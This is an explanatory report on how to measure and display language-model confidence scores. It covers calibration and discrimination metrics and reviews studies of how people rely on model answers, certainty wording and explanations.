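# Displaying language-model confidence scores when the model's calibration is imperfect

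## What a confidence score claims and how it can be wrong

A confidence score is a stated or computed probability that a particular answer from a language model is correct. Suppose a staff officer planning a road move asks a model which bridges on the route will carry a loaded tank transporter, and the interface shows "85% confident" beside the answer. The score is meant to help the officer decide whether to put the answer straight into the plan or spend an hour checking it with the engineers.

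The developer of such a tool can get the score from the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words or letters of its answer as it generates them. Another source is verbalized confidence, a number or phrase about its own certainty that the model writes as text. The displayed confidence is whatever the interface shows the officer about the probability, as a number, label, phrase or highlight.

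The answer about the bridges is either right or wrong, so no single outcome can show that 85% was the correct score. The score only makes sense for a group of answers. About 85 of every hundred answers with a score of 85% should be right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the similar example of a 60% chance of rain, which is a good forecast if it rains on 60% of the days that get it. This agreement between confidence and frequency is called calibration. Scores are overconfident when answers are right less often than the scores indicate, for example when only 60% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. They are underconfident when answers are right more often than the scores indicate. Language models are often overconfident.

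The 85% is also different from the model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it gets right in a set. An officer who knows that the model gets 70% of planning questions right still doesn't know whether its answer about the bridges is right. Li and Steyvers (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that benchmark results offer broad guidance, but a person deciding whether to accept one recommendation needs a signal about that recommendation.

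### What calibration gives the reader, and what it leaves out

Calibration matters because it lets a reader treat the score as the probability that the answer is right. Suppose checking an answer takes an hour, and a wrong answer in the plan would lead to five hours of rerouting. At a calibrated 85%, skipping the check loses 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 hours on average, less than the hour needed to check, so the officer should skip it. At 75%, the expected loss is 1.25 hours and the officer should check. The break-even point is 80%. Gopalan and Hu prove more generally that if predictions are perfectly calibrated, treating them as true probabilities is the best policy for anyone who sees only the predictions, whatever the possible losses are.

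Two calibrated scores for the same answer can differ. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecast might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different group of days. Calibration also holds only on average over all the questions. Suppose 1,000 answers have a score of 85% and 850 of them are right. If 100 of those answers are about bridges and only 40 of the 100 are right, the other 900 are right 90% of the time. The score is then perfectly calibrated overall but far too high for the answers about bridges.

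A second property, discrimination, is how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the scores' absolute level. In a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced players answered questions with the help of two AI systems, each of which showed a percentage beside its answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon, with a score of 93%, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with a score of 87%. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept it, but a team with no guess of its own that relied on the higher score would have lost the points. One such pair proves little, and the measure of discrimination below is a count over many pairs.

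### Three formulas

To measure either property, a developer needs a held-out set of questions with known answers, reserved for measuring or correcting the score. Let $N$ be the number of model answers, $c_i$ the score on answer $i$ (between 0 and 1), and $y_i$ the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similarly scored answers, weighted by group size. The developer sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by score (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and for each bin $B_m$ compares the mean score with the share of answers that are right:

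$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in the bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean score. An ECE of zero is perfect. Because the formula takes absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error. A nonzero ECE can be a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

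AUC (many papers write AUROC) measures discrimination. One way to picture it, from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), is as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUC is how often the bet wins. With $N_+$ correct answers, indexed by $i$, and $N_-$ incorrect ones, indexed by $j$,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\Bigl[I(c_i>c_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(c_i=c_j)\Bigr]$$

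where $I$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second term counts a tie as half a win. Some papers, Steyvers and colleagues among them, print the formula without it, which makes little difference when ties are rare but would give a score with the same value everywhere an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, and lower is better:

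$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

It depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is convenient when ranking systems but can hide which of the two is poor, as the next example shows.

### One hundred answers, two scores

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. Score A is 70% for every answer. Score B is 95% for each correct answer and 85% for each wrong one.

| | Score A | Score B |
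|---|---|---|
| Score on the 70 correct answers | 70% | 95% |
| Score on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |

Score A gives all 100 answers a score of 0.70, so they fall in one bin. The accuracy in that bin is also 0.70, so the ECE is zero. All 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are ties, so the AUC is 0.5. Score B gives the correct answers 0.95 and the incorrect ones 0.85, so it is underconfident by 0.05 on the first group, where accuracy is 1, and overconfident by 0.85 on the second, where accuracy is 0. Weighting these gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. The correct answer has the higher score in all 2,100 pairs, so the AUC is 1.

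If the officer has time to check 30 of the 100 answers, Score A gives no reason to pick one answer over another, and 30 random checks will find 9 errors on average. With Score B, the officer can start from the lowest scores and find all 30 errors. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, distinguishes calibration from informativeness using a predictor like Score A, which ignores the individual case and always gives the overall average. Such a predictor is perfectly calibrated, but a decision based on it can't adapt to the case.

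But Score B helps only a reader who knows what its values mean. All of them are above the officer's break-even point of 80%, so an officer who takes them at face value checks nothing and loses 150 hours to the 30 errors. With Score A, every answer is below the break-even point, and the officer spends 100 hours checking them all. Taken at face value, the miscalibrated score therefore does worse than the useless one. An officer who knows that 85% from Score B means "wrong" spends only 30 hours checking. But the officer can't tell from the screen whether the "85% confident" beside the answer about the bridges is a sound reason to skip the check or, as with Score B, a sure sign of an error.

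Score B can be fixed by recalibration, which uses answers known to be right or wrong to replace raw scores with corrected ones. Here, 95% becomes 100% and 85% becomes 0%. Recalibration can't fix Score A, because all 100 answers have the same score and would all get the same corrected score. Li and Steyvers make a similar distinction for real systems, where developers can often fix calibration after the fact, but improving discrimination typically requires changing the model's architecture or training.

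Milder versions of Score B exist. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong discrimination alongside high ECE in tests of open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Scores like Score A also exist, and a developer who reports only ECE has some incentive to produce one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the average outcome gets a measured calibration error at least as low as honest, informed predictions do, and often lower.

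The Brier score barely separates A from B, with A slightly better. It has three parts, which *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both scores. Score A has no calibration penalty and no resolution, so its total is 0.21. Score B has a calibration penalty of 0.2185, but its resolution, the extent to which accuracy differs between its groups, subtracts 0.21, so its total is 0.2185. Two very different scores can therefore have nearly the same Brier score, which is a good reason to ask for ECE and AUC separately.

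A weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. With bins 10 points wide, Score B's two values fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.29. With bins 20 points wide, both values fall between 80% and 100%, where the mean score is 0.92 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.22 even though no answer or score has changed. Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme example, without bins, in which changing each prediction by a tiny amount raises the ECE from zero to almost one half. An ECE reported without its binning isn't worth much, and small differences in ECE between two tools may mean nothing.

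### Over-reliance and under-reliance

ECE and AUC also apply to people. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, and computed both measures on those estimates as well as on the model's own scores. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between readers' confidence in the answers and the model's own scores. The discrimination gap is the difference in AUC between the model's own scores and readers' confidence. Their illustration of the problem is a wrong answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.46 and the reader 0.95. (Readers who see no score tend to overestimate accuracy.)

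What people believe about an answer can differ from what they do with it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree. In the example of 100 answers, two readers who each accept 70 agree with the model 70% of the time. One who picks at random will accept about 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, while one who accepts exactly the 70 correct answers makes no mistakes.

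Measuring only over-reliance is misleading, because any warning that scares readers off the tool will look like a success. A reader who rejects all 100 answers never over-relies on the tool, but also rejects the 70 that are correct. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a similar problem in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, on law-school reasoning questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. They tried three ways of making people more careful, which reduced over-reliance but generally reduced useful reliance as well. Only a plain disclaimer improved people's choices overall, and only on the law-school questions.

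Experiments on reliance are also more informative when experimenters record people's answers before showing them the advice, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may have been about to give it anyway. Gor and colleagues had each team commit to a guess first. Teams dropped a correct guess for a wrong AI answer (over-reliance) in 1.7% of opportunities, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer after a wrong guess (under-reliance) in 3.9%. These rates come from skilled players who had two systems to compare, and other readers may do much worse.

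The designer of the officer's tool first has to find out what readers believe about the answers when there is no score. The designer then chooses a source for the score and measures its calibration and discrimination. If the score discriminates but is miscalibrated, the designer can correct it, but then has to plan how to recheck it after each model update, since an update can change the error. Next, the designer chooses how to display the confidence and tests whether the display reduces one reliance error without raising the other. Finally, the designer decides whether to show the score at all.

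## What readers believe when no score is shown

A confidence score would add little to the officer's tool if readers could already tell right answers from wrong ones. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can do this. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant read 40 questions with a language model's answers and, usually, explanations. Without seeing the model's own confidence scores, they estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

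The answers came from three models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects from high school to professional level. GPT-4o mini (labeled "GPT-4o" in the paper's tables), a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered trivia questions. To compute the confidence score for a multiple-choice answer, the team took the model's token probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability of "true" relative to "false".

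In the first experiment, 122 participants saw default explanations, which a model writes when the prompt asks for an explanation and doesn't mention certainty or length.

| Model and questions | ECE, model's score | ECE, readers | AUC, model's score | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
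| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers' AUC of about 0.6 is only a little better than guessing, while the models' own scores reached 0.75 to 0.78.

The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mainly because readers were overconfident. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, even though that model's scores were somewhat too low and readers' estimates were often too high. On a related measure that penalizes only overconfidence, the value was 0.008 for the model and 0.084 for its readers.

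On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they picked the same one 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. So most participants knew too little about the subject to check the model's answer, and had to judge it by how the text read.

### Longer explanations and surer wording

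The second experiment tested which features of the text people were responding to. For 179 new participants, the team had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The long versions had no length limit, while the prompt for the short ones asked for as few words as possible. The remaining versions were bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

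| Median length in words | Long | Short | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Steyvers and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times more probable if two conditions differ than if they don't. Each step up in certainty raised readers' confidence, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones (a Bayes factor of 25) and short ones more than bare statements (above 100).

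Longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times more probable if length makes no difference to discrimination. Both AUCs are below the 0.59 to 0.60 of the first experiment, probably because each question appeared about equally often with each level of certainty. "I am sure" was therefore no sign of a correct answer, and readers who took it as one did worse.

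If the officer's tool shows a score and a new paragraph explaining it, officers may trust the answers more because of the paragraph. A fair test of the display has to keep the text the same length with and without the score.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses, which they did not test, about why a model would write a confident-sounding explanation for an answer to which it gives a low probability. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

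### Matching the wording to the model's score

Since readers respond to certainty phrases, a phrase chosen according to the score should convey some of the score's information. The team checked this by simulation, using a rule with two thresholds. For GPT-3.5, the rule chose "not sure" for scores up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above that. They then kept only the ratings from the second experiment where the participant had happened to see the phrase the rule would have chosen. No participant in the experiment used a system that chose its wording based on the model's confidence, although UC Irvine's press release (2025) describes the wording as linked to it.

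In the ratings that remained, readers' AUC was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o mini, which is 0.05 to 0.11 higher than with the default explanations. Their ECE fell to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o mini, the last of which is lower than GPT-4o mini's own ECE of 0.141. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain.

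Some of this improvement comes from tuning, because the team chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both still better than with default explanations, but only 52% of the pairs gave even moderate evidence of a higher AUC. The prompts also changed parts of the explanations other than the phrase. A model asked to explain why it was not sure gave reasons for doubt, and one short explanation of a correct answer ended by naming a different option as correct.

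The matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know what to put in its place. The officer, unlike the participants, can get the missing knowledge by spending an hour with the engineers. So the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence against showing uncertainty to people who can check.

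*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a more worrying result for matched wording. It tests how well the text of a response exposes its errors. The experimenters ranked responses by three measures of model confidence (token probabilities, verbalized confidence, and asking whether the answer was true) and rewrote the least confident share to sound uncertain. Hedging every response worked at least as well as hedging only some, whereas selective hedging would have worked best if the scores had identified the right responses to hedge. On that evidence, cautious wording helps a little and the score adds nothing. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Steyvers and colleagues, who measured readers' probability estimates, but a live test of matched wording should include a version that hedges everything.

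### How far the result carries

Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions evenly over the range of model scores, so the experiment had a larger share of low-scoring, difficult questions than the full question sets do. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who correctly judged the model's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment by 22 points. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 63% to 55%.

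This can't fully explain readers' overconfidence, because PaLM2's accuracy hardly changed (51% on the full set, 50% in the experiment), yet its readers had the highest calibration error of the three groups. The sampling also didn't make the models' discrimination look much better than it was. Their AUCs on the full sets were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.85, higher than in the experiment for two of the three.

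Most participants were not experts. Within the GPT-3.5 group, people who rated their knowledge of a topic highly had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, but there was no evidence of a real difference. Self-rated knowledge among members of the public is a poor proxy for expertise, so the study doesn't show how well real experts would do.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and better ones can close the calibration gap without any improvement in readers' judgment. Suppose readers give every answer an 80% chance of being right. If the model is right 55% of the time, they are overconfident by 25 points. If it is right 80% of the time, their estimates are perfectly calibrated but, like Score A, still don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap is therefore the more durable finding, and the one that matters to an officer with time to check only some of the answers.

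### Later experiments

Two experiments from 2026 used GPT-5, which is newer than any of these models. Both are relevant to whether people can spot the model's errors, but neither repeats the original design or compares readers' beliefs with the model's own scores.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking questions. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the experimenters had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the conclusion didn't follow. Participants accepted correct responses about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length. They caught the wrong ones 25% of the time when the response was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long.

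The advantage of medium length is much less certain. Each question had a response of only one length, so the seven wrong responses averaged two or three per length, and the medium-length ones may have been easier to recognize as wrong. The 95% intervals are wide, from 36% to 71% for medium responses and from 17% to 49% for long ones. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the shortest was longer than the typical short explanation in the earlier study. The results from Friedman and colleagues therefore don't contradict the finding that longer text raises confidence, but they are a reason not to assume that shorter text is always safer.

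Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning, using 50 people recruited through university class announcements. They planted one mistake in some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people picked the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the sound examples. With a format that states a plan and then carries it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format (26%, against 22% for step-by-step). With at most 50 judgments per format, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap in finding errors is large. A designer who asks officers which explanation they like best could easily pick one that makes errors harder to find.

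Asking people how much they trust an answer has a similar problem. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who missed a flaw in the model's reasoning often reported high trust, and their trust mostly followed whether they agreed with the conclusion.

Readers can also do worse than guessing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an answer with no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and only 67.2% of the right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. The experimenters attributed this to having deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so it probably wouldn't hold for ordinary questions. But when the obvious answer is wrong, readers will find a model that gives it more convincing than one that gives the right answer.

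### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many systems show some form of reasoning beside the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several forms on people who couldn't easily check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its intermediate reasoning. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

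The experiment had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. A second saw the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that R1 generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw explanations that another model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw one-sided explanations, which argued that the answer was correct, and the other saw two-sided explanations, which argued both for and against it.

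| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong ("false trust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People accepted 57.3% of all answers when they saw only the answer, 64.5% when they also saw a trace and 66.0% when they also saw a one-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that both increase false trust compared with showing no explanation. But in their own data, false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote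 and suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

The confusion comes partly from the ratio, which falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, as happened with the reasoning trace. Over-reliance is easier to see in the column of wrong answers accepted. Only the one-sided explanation raised that figure above the baseline, and by less than 4 points.

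Two-sided explanations seem to have made people more cautious than the trace did, without making them better at judging answers. People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than those who saw the trace, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, against 53.8% with no explanation. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations as the only kind that genuinely helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but this comparison doesn't support that. Two-sided explanations did have the lowest rate of wrong answers accepted, and the added caution can be the right choice when accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

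All of these differences are uncertain. With 25 people per condition judging four wrong answers each, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7 points. The drop in wrong answers accepted with the two-sided explanation, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about one standard error. The rise in right answers accepted with the trace, from 60.4% to 75.0%, is about two. The main text includes no significance tests.

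Prior knowledge also seemed to matter. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, judgments were correct 46.7% of the time with no explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one and 58.9% with the trace. Participants who said they knew the answer were correct most often with no explanation (80.0%) and least often with the two-sided one (61.5%). This second group made far fewer judgments, so its figures are less reliable. But an argument against a correct answer could plausibly make someone who had it right doubt it, so designers should test two-sided explanations on experts before giving them to experts in practice.

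Here too, people's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them judge answers correctly. People called the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time, more than any other kind. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer more often (86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they didn't) but judged it correctly less often (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

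### The model's own certainty phrases

Models sometimes write phrases such as "I think it's" or "It is definitely", which readers may treat like confidence scores. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines how often these phrases are justified and how people respond to them. Models rarely use such phrases unprompted, so the researchers gave them examples to follow. GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, adding a phrase to each answer. Human annotators, and classifiers trained on their labels, graded each phrase as weak, moderate or strong.

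In English, 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 36% for the larger Llama model and 38% for the smaller one. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used confident phrases. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever phrase they used, so their wording did not help identify errors.

To test reliance, the team recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Each participant saw hard geography questions in both languages. They were shown only the beginning of a response, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the response or look up the answer later. They relied on strong phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

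GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, but the bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged response in Japanese than on one in English. Rathi and colleagues estimate how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer by multiplying the rate of reliance on strong phrases by the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate is higher in Japanese (11.7%) than in English (7.5%).

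Multiplying the reliance rates by the error rates gives only rough estimates, because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions. Participants also never saw a complete answer, which they might have found implausible. Relying heavily on a strong phrase isn't always a mistake. In English, 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right, so using them two-thirds of the time isn't obviously too much. For the smaller Llama model, only 62% were right, and a reader who sees "It is definitely" can't tell which rate applies.

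Participants relied most on plain responses with no certainty phrase, such as "The answer is". Models usually answer this way when they aren't asked to express doubt.

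## Getting a score from the model and measuring its error

A plain response to the officer's question about the bridges contains no score. The tool's designer can get one from four main sources.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probabilities for each token | Almost none |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | The same probabilities, or repeated calls | One short call, or about ten |
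| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few words of output |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text only | About ten full answers, plus calls to compare them |

### How each source works

For a multiple-choice question, the developer reads the token probabilities of the answer letters (a token is a word or piece of a word). Suppose A gets 0.60, the other letters get 0.20 in total, and words such as "The" get the remaining 0.20. The score for A is then 0.60, or 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 if the developer rescales the letter probabilities to sum to 1, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Papers use the same name for both versions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, task and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case the ECE was 0.891 without rescaling and 0.066 with it.

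Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to get, because the model computes them anyway, but companies don't always provide them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable ones for OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models, and for GPT-4o they got only those of the five most probable tokens at each step. They also point out that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C at the end is high even if the earlier steps were doubtful.

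A long free-text answer has hundreds of tokens, and there is no good way to combine their probabilities. Their product depends mostly on the answer's length. If every token has a probability of 99%, the product is about 6% for an answer of 286 tokens and practically zero for one of 2,403. The geometric mean is 99% for both, but it gives every token equal weight, so in an answer about a bridge, the word "the" counts as much as a token in the load limit.

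A developer can make a second call to ask the model whether its answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true", known as P(True). A developer who can't get probabilities can ask ten times and count how often the model replies "true". The method reduces an answer of any length to one token, but it gives only one score for the whole answer. If the model's answer to the officer describes six bridges and is wrong about one, neither "true" nor "false" is a useful verdict, and a score of 60% doesn't show which bridge needs checking.

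Verbalized confidence has the same problem with long answers, but it works with any model and adds almost no cost. The developer asks for a number in the prompt, sometimes explaining the scale, for example that 50 means a coin flip. The numbers tend to be coarse. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, models without a separate reasoning stage gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models in 61.1%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected scores from three small open reasoning models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the scores were below 50%, and the scores on wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the scores on right ones. An officer who wanted to check the lowest-scored answers first would find many ties.

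Sometimes a model gives no usable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that with one rewording of the task prompt, Mistral-7B gave almost no readable scores on three of five tasks, although it usually gave readable ones with other wordings. A tool that relies on verbalized confidence therefore needs a rule for what to display when the number is missing.

To measure agreement among repeated samples, the developer asks the same question several times, with the randomness in the model's output switched on, and counts how often the answers match. If eight of ten answers say that the bridge will carry the transporter, that answer's score is 80%. Ten samples can only give multiples of 10%, and if the model would give this answer 80% of the time in the long run, the score has a standard error of about 13 points. A wrong answer that the model gives every time will score 100%.

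With free text, the developer has to decide which answers match, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. A common solution is to have another model group the responses by meaning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, did this with five responses per question and calculated semantic entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many different meanings. Semantic entropy can rank answers by certainty, but it isn't a probability, so it must be converted before a developer can display it as a percentage. It also requires token probabilities, which counting matching answers does not.

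### Which source works on long answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison on long answers. It uses 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models to science and mathematics questions, with ten responses to each prompt. The average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on expert-level science questions. The study applied four methods to the same stored responses, so differences in the methods' results can't come from differences between the answers.

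Only agreement among the final answers was well calibrated. Verbalized confidence clustered on a few high values, and it had no correlation with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. OpenAI's open reasoning models, gpt-oss, did somewhat better on the hardest questions. The token-based method was not well calibrated either, although it was a more careful version of multiplying token probabilities that checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning.

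In this experiment, a long answer means long reasoning that leads to a single conclusion, such as a number or a verdict on one multiple-choice option. Having a single conclusion made it possible to count agreement automatically. A written assessment of a whole road move has no single conclusion, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. The designer could instead split the assessment into questions with short answers, one for each bridge, and score each separately. This would require ten samples for every bridge.

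### How large the errors were in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested verbalized confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that the answers could not end up in training data. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, looking up a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. The last column of the table is the Brier score the model would have had with a constant score equal to its own accuracy, like Score A earlier. For an accuracy of $a$, that is $a(1-a)$.

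| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
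| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' scores are clearly informative. Claude Opus 4.6 has a Brier score of 0.103, far below the 0.182 of a constant score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have had a much better Brier score if it had given 55% every time, even though it is newer than most of the models that outperformed it. A designer therefore can't assume that a recent model from a leading company gives usable scores.

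ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the Brier score of someone who guesses at random among four options and gives a confidence of 25%. That baseline is misleading, because a random guesser is wrong so often that a low score is a safe prediction. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five, but it got two-thirds of the questions right and its scores beat a constant one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite did worse than a constant score, which is a much more serious failure.

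The benchmark's questions are also unlike most real ones, and all three companies have since released newer models. So the figures are better evidence of how much models differ than of any current model's error on the officer's questions.

Michael and colleagues looked at how the error depends on difficulty. Across 11 models and six sets of questions, the average verbalized confidence was 88% and the average accuracy 79%. But the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the same test could be hard for one model and easy for another. On logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test, GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, while o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%. (Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, but the difference is far too large to be chance.)

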